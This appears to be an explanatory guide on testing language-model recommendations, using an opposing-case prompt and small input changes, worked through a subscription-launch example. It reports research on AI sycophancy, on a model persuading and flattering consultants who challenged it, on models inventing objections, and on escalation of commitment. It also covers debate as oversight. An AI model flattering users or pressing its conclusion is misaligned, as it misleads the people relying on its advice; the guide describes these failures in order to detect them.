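# Testing AI recommendations by the strongest opposing case and by small changes to their inputs

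## What do the two tests check?

People ask large language models (programs such as ChatGPT or Claude, which produce text in reply to text) for recommendations, such as whether to take a job, settle a lawsuit or launch a product. The reply usually includes well-written reasons, so it is hard to tell a sound recommendation from a merely fluent one. Two tests can help before anyone acts on the answer. In the *reverse-premise test*, a person asks a model in a separate conversation to argue from the opposite conclusion, then checks that argument. In the *fragility test*, the person changes one or more inputs by a small, plausible amount and sees whether the decision reverses. A chat window and a spreadsheet are enough to run both tests.

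### A launch decision

Suppose a company can spend $3.6 million now to launch a subscription product. It expects 1,000 new customers at launch, a group 20% larger a year later, and one 20% larger again the year after that. Each customer costs $1,000 to win and yields a margin of $600 (revenue less the cost of serving them) when they join and at the start of each further year they stay. Retention, the share of customers who stay from one year to the next, is 80%. The company discounts at 10% a year, which means it values $1.10 due in a year at $1 today, because money in hand could earn a return. If it doesn't launch, it keeps the $3.6 million.

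The finance director writes all this down as a *brief*, a fixed statement of the facts, the two options and the goal, which is to end up with the most money in today's terms. She pastes the brief into a chat, and the model recommends "launch". The input values that produced this recommendation are the *base case*.

It's hard to judge by eye whether "launch" is right, because a customer costs more to win than they bring in during their first year, a fifth of customers leave every year, and the largest group arrives last. The way the model produces its replies also means that a confident one doesn't prove "launch" is right.

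### How a model arrives at "launch"

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early predictions are largely random, but they improve over millions of sentences. The model produces a recommendation in the same way, extending the brief one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time with text that plausibly follows it. Newer "reasoning" systems, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, use extra computing power to generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Those steps may well include a proper discounting calculation, but they are also generated text and can contain errors.

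The model continues the text of the current *session*, meaning one conversation. If the finance director mentioned in another chat last week that the board is keen on the product, the remark doesn't reach the model today, but it does if she typed it ten lines above the brief. Memory features can change this, because many assistants place a profile of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before the new question, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out. A chat that looks new may therefore begin with text that nobody typed into it.

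Chance can also change the answer. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software draws one at random, which is called *sampling*. Several continuations are usually plausible (she might have turned right, or around, or back), so the same question can get different answers, as OpenAI acknowledges. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the output should never vary.

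A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting on an open model, Qwen3-235B, and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The paper traces the variation to server load, because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, and hence how it rounds them. This difference is harmless, since Queens is in New York City, but the same mechanism could switch a recommendation between "launch" and "don't launch" when the two continuations are about equally probable. Interpreting a changed answer therefore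 requires the *repeat-run baseline*, which is how often the recommendation changes when exactly the same prompt runs again.

The pull towards agreement is harder to spot than chance variation. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) credits Perez and colleagues with introducing the concept in 2022, as a systematic bias that comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and argues that researchers have used the word loosely since. In RLHF, developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text by rewarding outputs that fit human preferences and penalising those that don't.

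*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this could go wrong. Suppose the people who compare answers tend to favour the one that accepts the question's premise. A reward model, which learns from those comparisons to score answers, can then learn to score agreement highly. Training the language model to get high scores then makes it agree more, even with false premises.

The evidence that people comparing replies favour agreement is weaker than the story suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded three large collections of human preference judgments. In one, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%, which is close to no preference. The gap was often largest where the user was right and the reply should have agreed. Training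 on human approval therefore looks like one plausible contributor to sycophancy, though probably an inconsistent one.

The same researchers count agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate, meaning that the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. A company that has planned a product presumably hopes to hear "launch", but this doesn't make the answer sycophantic, since it may also be correct.

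Users also can't rely on a feeling that something is off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the models behind them more. The experiments dealt with personal conflicts, where there is no spreadsheet to check, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and others used in the study. The 49% figure is therefore weak evidence about investment advice. The finding about trust seems more likely to apply there, because it concerns how people react to being told they are right.

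Other text in the session also affects how often a model agrees inappropriately. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, and 14.0% of the time with those who seemed open to it. The users were synthetic and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in everyday use. They are still a good reason to switch memory off before running either test and to avoid mentioning the board's enthusiasm in the brief.

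### The two tests and their other names

For the reverse-premise test, the finance director opens a new session, pastes in the same brief and asks for the strongest argument that the company should not launch, called the *opposing case*. She uses a new session partly because a model may defend its own advice rather than reconsider it when challenged. MIT Sloan reports that when consultants challenged a model's suggestions in the same conversation, it tried harder to persuade them.

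Checking the opposing case is part of the test, because a model told to attack a recommendation will produce objections even if the recommendation has no weak points. Yule Guttenbeil, a lawyer who routinely asks AI to attack his strongest documents, writes in *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026) that "almost every time" it invents weak points instead of finding them. This is one practitioner's experience, but the same could happen in the example. The opposing case might assert that products of this kind typically lose half their subscribers in the first year. If true, that would seriously undermine the recommendation, so somebody has to check it. Exame's *Não peça só respostas à IA* (2026), a Brazilian article of workplace advice, also recommends proposing, contesting and then verifying. It adds that the contrary answer isn't necessarily the right one.

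For the fragility test she goes back to the base case and moves an input, say retention from 80% to 78%. What counts as a small, plausible change depends on how well the company knows the figure. Two points is a lot if 80% rests on ten years of records for a near-identical product, and very little if it comes from a pilot with 50 customers. She can run the test by calculation, looking for the *reversal point*, the value at which the two options are equally good. Or she can give the altered brief to the model and see whether its recommendation *flips* from one option to the other. (A move from "launch" to "uncertain" is a different event, and she should count it separately.)

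Neither name is standard. Search Engine Journal's protocol for marketing teams includes an "inverse-premise prompt" as half of a "devil's advocate test". The other half asks the model to criticise the original argument as an outsider with no stake in it. This differs somewhat from making an opposing case, which has to give reasons for keeping the money as well as find flaws in the case for launching. TechRadar's *Le hack ChatGPT que personne n'utilise* suggests typing "convince me otherwise" into the same chat, and sensibly notes that the second answer rebalances the first without cancelling it.

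"Stress test" is even more ambiguous. The workshop page *Stress-Test Any Plan with a Fresh AI Chat* uses it for a critical review in a new session, while Bailey's *How to Stress Test AI Decisions* uses it for both varying the inputs and trying to break the logic. Anyone who reports that a recommendation "passed a stress test" should say which kind of test they mean.

The fragility test is related to an older method, *sensitivity analysis*. The 2018 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, described this as exploring how expected outcomes respond to changes in key inputs, as quoted in Designing Buildings' *Sensitivity analysis*. The Treasury calls the reversal point the *switching value*, which the same edition, as quoted in Designing Buildings' *Switching value*, defined as "the value a key input variable would need to take" for the recommendation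 to change. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* gives the two ideas separate chapters. They can produce different results, since the profit from a launch can swing widely with retention while launching remains the better choice. The fragility test checks whether the choice changes. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model can also give different answers to the same input, which complicates the test.

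### Three things that can be wrong

A recommendation to launch can be unsafe to act on because of the argument, the decision problem or the adviser.

The fault lies in the *argument* when the reasoning has missed an objection. For example, many of the new subscribers might be existing customers who already buy a one-off version of the product, so part of the $600 margin is money the company already earns. Small changes to growth or retention will never expose this, because the overlap with existing customers isn't among the inputs. The reverse-premise test can expose it, because a model that has to argue against launching is more likely to look for what the first answer left out, although it may not find it.

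The *decision problem* is that the two options are nearly equal. Even if the argument is complete and the model is steady, slightly lower retention would make it better to keep the money. The options would be just as close if the company had never consulted an AI. The fragility test finds this closeness, and should do so by calculation. An opposing case may well include the objection that 80% retention is optimistic, but the finance director would still not know how much lower retention would have to be to change the decision.

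The *adviser* is at fault when the model changes its answer for no good reason. Glenn Sanford, chief executive of eXp World Holdings, gives an example in *The AI Lawyer Trap* (2025). He described a fictional contract dispute to an AI system while posing as the head of Company A, and it put A's chance of winning at 65%. When he posed as the head of Company B, with the facts unchanged, it put A's chance at 25%. This anecdote illustrates the fault but is weak evidence, because he describes only one answer for each side and sampling may account for some of the gap.

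Models sometimes change a correct answer even when a user pushes back without offering any information, as in "Are you sure?". Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a distinct set of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that respond to such pushback by suppressing the original, correct answer and promoting a revised one. These heads differ from the ones that carry an opinion the user has stated outright. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check a recommendation, since the model may change its answer only because of the pushback.

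To test the adviser, the finance director has to run the fragility test by giving the model the changed inputs, including both *relevant changes*, which should affect the decision, and *irrelevant* ones, which shouldn't. Lower retention is a relevant change, while replacing "80% stay" with "one customer in five leaves each year" is an irrelevant one. If the recommendation flips after that rewording more often than the repeat-run baseline, no fact about the product explains the problem. The reverse-premise test is a much weaker test of the adviser, because a model that argues against launching when told to is following an instruction, which is no sign that its advice is unstable.

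When a small change to an input reverses a recommendation, it can mean that the decision is close or that the model is unstable. If retention falls from 80% to 78% and the model switches to "don't launch", the switch is correct if the reversal point, the retention rate at which the better choice changes, lies between those two figures. If the reversal point is far from both, the model's answer is unstable. The two cases look identical in the chat window, so telling them apart requires calculating the reversal point. The calculation also catches the opposite failure, in which the model still recommends "launch" when retention is well below the reversal point.

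Neither test can confirm that the brief is accurate. If the 80% in it is a typing error for 60%, every session starts from the same wrong number. The opposing case may include doubts about the figure, and the fragility test can show how much an error in it would matter, but only a check against the company's own records will reveal the error.

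## How is the strongest opposing case obtained, and why in a separate session?

The finance director has a recommendation to launch and wants the best argument for keeping the money. The text she gives the model should include the facts and the option it must argue for, but nothing about the recommendation she already has. She can do this in a few sessions in an ordinary chat window. The evidence for the procedure is uneven, and support for one popular claim, that a model finds more errors in its own work when it reviews it in a new session, is weaker than its proponents hoped.

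### Running the test

She starts by freezing the brief, which means saving the text she gave to the first session and leaving it alone until the test is over. If she improves the wording halfway through, she can't tell whether a new argument came from the instruction or from the edit. It helps to number the facts from the start, so that the model can point to them:

> A company is deciding whether to launch a subscription product, given these facts. (1) Launching costs $3.6 million now. (2) The company expects 1,000 new customers at launch, 1,200 a year later and 1,440 the year after that. (3) Winning a customer costs $1,000. (4) Each customer yields a margin of $600 on joining and again at the start of each further year they stay. (5) From one year to the next, 80% of customers stay. (6) The company discounts at 10% a year. If it does not launch, it keeps the $3.6 million. It wants the most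 money in today's terms.

This version is rather short. *Stress-Test Any Plan with a Fresh AI Chat*, from Vanderbilt's AI Law Lab, advises at least 200 words and warns that a three-sentence sketch produces a shallow review. It would help to add the source of each figure, who the expected customers are and what else the company sells them. Without that last fact, a model has no basis for estimating the overlap with existing customers. The brief should include facts such as "a pilot kept 40 of its 50 customers" and leave out opinions such as "the product team is confident about retention".

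Next she opens a new session with memory switched off. The Vanderbilt page suggests saving the review prompt in a Claude project or a custom GPT, to avoid pasting it each time, and optionally adding reference documents. In this test those documents would act as a second brief, so every session should have the same ones or none.

The new session should not contain the first answer, the name of whoever gave it, or any hint of which option she would like to win. If the first answer is there, the model will probably spend its words rebutting the points in it, and may miss whatever that answer missed. Naming an author ("our chief executive thinks...") gives the model somebody to defer to. Her preference can also leak out through harmless phrases. "Play devil's advocate" implies that she holds the other view, and "I'm worried we're rushing this" suggests which answer would please her. A plain instruction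 to argue for one of two options gives away much less:

> Using only the brief below, write the strongest honest case for "do not launch". After each claim, give the number of the fact that supports it, or write "assumption". For each assumption, say what evidence would settle it. Consider the premises that matter most to the decision, including any the brief does not state. If the case is weak, say so and do not pad it. Use at most 400 words.

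The labels are the most useful part of this prompt, because without them a supported claim and an unsupported one can sound equally convincing. Suppose the reply says that a customer who leaves after one year has cost $1,000 and brought in only $600. Facts 3 and 4 support this, and anyone can confirm it in seconds. It is also less damaging than it sounds, because a proper calculation of the launch already includes those losses. Now suppose the reply adds that later customers will cost more than $1,000 each, because the easiest ones to reach sign up first. Nothing in the brief supports this, so the reply should label it "assumption" and name the evidence that would settle it, such as what the company paid per customer as its earlier campaigns grew. Models can mislabel claims, so she still has to check that each numbered fact supports the claim next to it.

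The sentence about unstated premises comes from research on debating. *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT* (Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of prompt by having three models write counter-arguments on 100 debate topics. In one of its examples, the argument that schools should abolish homework because it infringes on free time depends on the unstated premise that free time is more productive. The best single-step prompt asked the model to consider both stated and unstated premises and gave it criteria for choosing a critical one. GPT-4o, acting as judge, ranked the resulting counter-arguments in the top positions for overall strength 65% of the time, compared with 53% for those from a plain request.

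Splitting the same work into separate steps (list the premises, choose one, attack it) gave weaker results. The researchers suggest that a premise the model invents in an early step carries through to the later ones. Human debating experts scored only some of the material and agreed only loosely, so the study justifies adding a sentence to the prompt but not an elaborate procedure.

The permission to report a weak case comes from *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You*, a practitioner's account of testing code, documents and plans. Its prompt tells the model to say if the work survived instead of inventing objections, though the author admits that models sometimes invent them anyway. Under another of its rules, a model that constructs an attack and can't tell whether it succeeds must report the work as refuted. This rule suits software better than investment, because every launch faces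 some objections that nobody can settle in advance, so the company would never launch anything.

She then opens another new session and asks for the case for "launch", changing only the name of the option in the prompt. She needs a new case because the first answer was a reply to an open question and probably included some caveats, whereas the opposing case is one-sided by design. Comparing those two would favour keeping the money for reasons unrelated to the product. Both cases have the same word limit because a longer case has room for more points and may look stronger simply because of its length. She can also compare the matched cases to decide what to check first. If the case for launching assumes that customers will always cost $1,000 to win, and the opposing case gives reasons to doubt that, the obvious thing to check is the company's past marketing costs.

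Finally, somebody checks the objections one at a time, so that a strong objection doesn't lend credibility to a weak one beside it. A new session can help with claims that rest on the brief:

> Here is a brief and one claim about it. Try to show that the claim is false, using only the brief. Answer "holds", "fails" or "cannot tell", and explain why.

This step may remove most of the list. In one run described in the refutation article, a panel of models reported 29 defects, and only five proved real. The author discards any finding that the checking model can't decide. That makes sense for a software bug, which somebody can usually reproduce, but nobody can reproduce a customer's behaviour in a chat window. If the model answers "cannot tell", the finance director should instead check the company's records or ask someone who has run a similar launch. An objection that survives these checks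 may still not be decisive, because launching may be worth more than keeping the money even if the objection is right.

### Other ways to ask for opposition

People also ask a model to criticise a finished recommendation, or to imagine that the plan has already failed. The three variants differ mainly in how much of the original decision the second session includes.

| Variant | Text in the second session | Suited to finding | Likely to miss |
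|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing the opposite premise | The brief and the option to argue for | Reasons for keeping the money that the first answer never considered | Mistakes in the first answer's own reasoning |
| Criticising the finished recommendation | The brief, the recommendation and its reasons | Errors in those reasons, such as a slip in the discounting | Considerations outside the recommendation's framing |
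| Imagining that the plan has failed | The brief and a statement that the company launched and lost money | Sequences of events that could lead to a loss | What the company gives up by not launching |

For the second variant, the finance director might paste in the recommendation and write, "List any errors in this reasoning, and quote the sentence that contains each one." Only this variant can catch a wrong calculation in the first answer, because the others don't include that answer. The drawback is that the model starts from the topics in that answer instead of choosing its own.

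The third variant gives the model a short story: "It is three years from now. The company launched, and has lost most of its $3.6 million. Describe the likeliest ways this happened, starting from the facts in the brief." The model will explain the failure even if it was unlikely, because the prompt presents the failure as fact. A fairer version adds a second session, with a story in which the company kept its money and came to regret it. This second story is also the right one when the original recommendation was "do not launch".

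The Vanderbilt prompt combines the last two variants. A company using it asks the model for the top three ways the plan could fail, what an experienced person would expect to find in the plan, which assumptions look unrealistic, and a final verdict of "proceed" or "revise first", but not for a case in favour of an alternative. The company would therefore learn a lot about the weaknesses of launching but might learn nothing about the merits of keeping the money. The verdict also deserves less attention than the individual findings, because the model has been told to find problems.

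The best first step is to ask a second session to argue the opposite premise, because this request reveals the least about the first session. It then makes sense to ask another session to criticize the recommendation.

### Does a new session find more errors?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test. Song used Claude Opus 4.6 to write ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and to plant five errors in each. In one code module, for example, a function that should have skipped weekends skipped only Sundays. The same model then looked for the errors in each piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

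The table gives the results. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two into one score, and 100% means that the review found every planted error and raised no false alarms.

| Condition | Text available to the reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
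| Single review in the old session | The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the original request | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the old session | The full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the new session and the second review in the old one (28.6% against 21.7%) is robust. The new session's 1.5-point lead over a single review in the old session could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would turn up about a quarter of the time if there were no real difference. Its lead over a new session that also contained the original request narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

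The first version of the paper reported that the new session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. Song re-examined the records and found that the new session came first only in the first run, with 37.2%, and scored 25.0% and 23.7% in later runs. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so no one can confirm that they were unedited model output. With that run included, all three gaps would be significant.

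Language also complicates the comparison. The work was in Korean, and the reviews were in Korean in the old sessions but in English in the new ones. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring matched keywords against a Korean list of errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores. The net effect could have favored either set of sessions, even in the one robust result.

The experiment gives the finance director a reason not to keep typing "anything else wrong?" into the old chat, but it isn't good evidence that a new session works better than a single critical review in the old one. It also tested a different task from hers. The model looked for planted errors, which have known locations and correct answers, and none of the four conditions asked it to argue for a different conclusion. Even the best recall was below 30%, so a review that finds nothing is weak evidence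 that the work is sound.

### What changes when the first answer is visible

The stronger argument for separation is that replies in the old session are hard to interpret. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told each model the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had invented so that they could choose both. They sometimes left the model's own first answer in the conversation and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

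The main model in the study, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Sampling accounts for some of the switching. Separately, seeing its first answer again raised the model's confidence in that answer even when the adviser's answer was blanked out and added no information, which suggests a bias toward the first answer.

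The same model also gave criticism too much weight. The researchers used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much the advice should have changed the model's confidence. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by roughly the right amount. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still had about twice the proper effect.

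The finance director would face both distortions if she challenged "launch" in the original chat. The model might keep its recommendation because "launch" is already in the chat, or drop it because she objected. She couldn't tell from the reply which had happened, or whether the two effects had partly cancelled out.

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible first answer had come from a different model. The attachment disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This supports leaving out the author's name when she pastes a recommendation into a new session for criticism, and certainly supports not telling the model that the recommendation is its own. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same attachment to visible answers. However, these were quiz questions with one-letter replies, and the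 effect might be larger or smaller for a long recommendation with reasons.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a related asymmetry. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and measured how often the model still reached the correct answer. For instance, a model might correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 = 3 but let the same error stand in its own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own text, a gap the paper calls the "self-correction blind spot". Pasting a recommendation into a new session puts it in the user's message, where these models were better at correcting errors.

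This is a weaker reason for separation than the headline figure suggests, because the errors were planted. In a further test, models were shown their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message and caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many they had the knowledge to catch. Reasoning models, which most people would now use for a decision like this, had a small or negative blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot in the other models by 89.3%, so a new session isn't the only remedy.

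The consultants who met more persuasion when they challenged a model had a task close to the finance director's. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a suggestion, the model first added statistics and other supporting material. When they questioned it further, it apologised, flattered them and gave new assurances of effort, but its conclusion stayed the same. If they persisted, it used a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

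That seems to contradict the finding that "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer. Both can be true, since Kumaran and colleagues observed attachment to a first answer and oversensitivity to criticism in the same model. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model, the question and how confident the model is in its answer. The consulting study doesn't show that a new session would have solved the problem, because Walsh describes no comparison with one. GPT-4 is also several generations old, but the advice to check facts outside the chat is sound however newer models behave.

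In experiments by Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), having made an earlier choice was not enough to make OpenAI's o4-mini stick to it, which limits the argument for a separate session. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested the model for *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what one has already put in. The model had $10 million to invest in one of two company divisions and later another $20 million to divide between them. When its first choice had done badly, it gave that division $4.65 million on average, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the choice. When the first choice had done well, it gave that division over $14 million. As an adviser, it supported none of 500 proposals to put more money into a failing division.

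Other text in the prompt made a large difference. In one experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. It gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The scenario is extreme, and the model may have just been playing the part. Still, a line like "I've spent three years building this product" expresses a milder form of the same personal stake, and is best left out of the brief.

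Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss the investment over three rounds of messages. Escalation occurred in 99.2% of discussions between equals and in 46.2% of those where one copy made the final decision. These figures need checking because the paper gives the average share for one of the divisions as 0.46 and 0.99 in the two groups but 0.49 overall, which is impossible for groups of almost equal size. Even so, the result is a reason to keep the cases for and against launching in separate sessions and have a person compare them, instead of asking two models to talk until they agree.

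### How much does a different model help?

A new session removes the earlier conversation but leaves the model's training unchanged. If the model has learned a mistaken idea of how long subscribers usually stay, every session with that model can repeat it, including the one that argues against launching and the ones that check the objections. Using another company's model may not fix this, because different models often make the same mistakes.

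*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors also affect the checking step. When one model's answers were used to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

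Forecasts matter more for the launch, since its value depends on future growth and retention. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. If one of these models is too optimistic about retention, the others probably are too, so their agreement on 80% would add little support for that figure.

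Research on checking answers is more encouraging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) and measured how much more often an answer was right once a model had approved it. Checking by a different family of models (Qwen checking Llama, for example) helped most, and self-checking helped least. The benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Stronger models were also more likely to approve a wrong answer if it came from themselves or their own family. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, so a second model may be better at finding an error in the discounting than at judging whether 80% retention is realistic.

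Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), comes closest to testing the finance director's choice between running the same model twice and adding a different one. It reused the 30 pieces of work and added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. One new-session review by the original model found 27.1% of the planted errors, and two together found 42.7%. Replacing one of the two with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%, a statistically significant gain of 14 points.

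However, much of the gain may come from having a capable reviewer rather than from the difference between the models, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Flash scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work in a new session. A sensible second model is therefore the strongest one available from another developer. If that isn't possible, running the opposing-case prompt twice in new sessions of the same model is a reasonable substitute, assuming that objections accumulate the way planted errors do.

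A second model is more useful for collecting objections than for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If three models recommend launching and a fourth points out that the new subscribers may already be customers, the finance director should still check how many are.

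## What does a strong opposing case show?

A persuasive case against a recommendation is weak evidence that the recommendation is wrong. The finance director now has two cases of up to 400 words, one for launching and one for keeping the money, and both read well. She should have expected this, because most real decisions have considerations on both sides and she told the model to find the strongest ones. Whether or not launching is a mistake, the opposing case will probably mention that the company pays $3.6 million up front and loses $400 on every customer in the first year.

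### When both cases sound equally confident

Search Engine Journal's *The 4-Step Test That Catches AI Errors Before They Shape Your Strategy* tells marketing teams that if the opposite case sounds as confident as the original and has as much evidence behind it, "the conclusion likely came from the prompt rather than the data". The article offers no data for this rule, but the rule makes sense for leading questions. Someone who asks "Why should we launch?" will get reasons to launch. If "Why shouldn't we?" gets an equally good answer, the wording of the question may have determined the recommendation.

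The finance director didn't ask a leading question, so the rule doesn't apply to her test. Only the two later cases came from prompts that specified the conclusion, and their equal confidence is no evidence of where the first answer came from.

The rule also fails when the options are nearly equal. If launching is only slightly better, both cases will have good evidence and describe the decision accurately, but "launch" is still correct and came from the data. A bad recommendation can also pass. If the model knows little about how subscriptions take sales from one-off products, it may write a weak opposing case that leaves out the most serious problem.

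A model can write confidently about anything, so comparing how confident the cases sound is of little use. The part of the rule about evidence is more useful because the finance director can count the supported claims in each case.

### How far should the odds move?

Evidence against a recommendation is informative to the extent that it turns up more often when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the evidence's frequency among wrong recommendations by its frequency among right ones. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the old odds that the recommendation is wrong by this ratio gives the new odds.

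Suppose she gives "launch" a 70% chance of being right before she runs the test. Out of 1,000 such recommendations, 700 would be right and 300 wrong. If a strong-sounding opposing case turns up for 80% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, it turns up for 560 right recommendations and 270 wrong ones. About 67% of those 830 recommendations are right, so reading a strong-sounding opposing case should lower her confidence by less than three percentage points.

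A *decisive objection* is a claim that survives checking and is serious enough to make keeping the money the better option. Even a right recommendation can face one if a check goes wrong, for instance when somebody misreads old sales records. Suppose decisive objections turn up for 10% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. That would be 70 right recommendations and 150 wrong ones, so when such an objection turns up, the chance that "launch" is right falls to 70 in 220, or about 32%.

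| Result of the test | Frequency if "launch" is right | Frequency if "launch" is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that "launch" is right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposing case sounds strong | 80% | 90% | 1.125 | 67% |
| The opposing case sounds weak | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 82% |
| A decisive objection survives checking | 10% | 50% | 5 | 32% |
| No decisive objection survives checking | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 81% |

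These frequencies are illustrative, and the true ones depend on the model, the type of decision and how careful the checking is. With these figures, she learns more from a weak opposing case than from a strong one, but weak ones are rare. Finding no decisive objection is reassuring, but it still leaves about a one in five chance that "launch" is wrong, because no decisive objection turns up for half of the wrong recommendations either.

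The result depends heavily on how carefully objections are checked. If careless checking lets through a supposedly decisive objection to 40% of correct recommendations instead of 10%, finding such an objection lowers the chance that the recommendation is right only to about 65%. An objection that nobody has checked properly therefore provides about as much evidence as a well-written case.

### Experiments with one adviser and with two

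Researchers have studied a similar problem, called *scalable oversight*, in which a less capable judge must supervise a more capable model. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it, while in *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Asking for an opposing case brings the person's position closer to that of the judge in a debate.

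Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They argued by analogy with the theory of computation that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far too hard for the judge alone (explained in Arnesen and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They also ran experiments in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images.

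Later experiments replaced the perfect debaters with people and then with language models. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and found that debate improved the judge's accuracy. In their consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues also found gains when language models debated questions about a text hidden from the judge.

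Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did slightly worse hearing a debate than hearing only the adviser when the adviser had chosen the correct answer, but much better when it had chosen the wrong one. This is the best argument from the early work for requesting an opposing case. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another 2024 result that supports it, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

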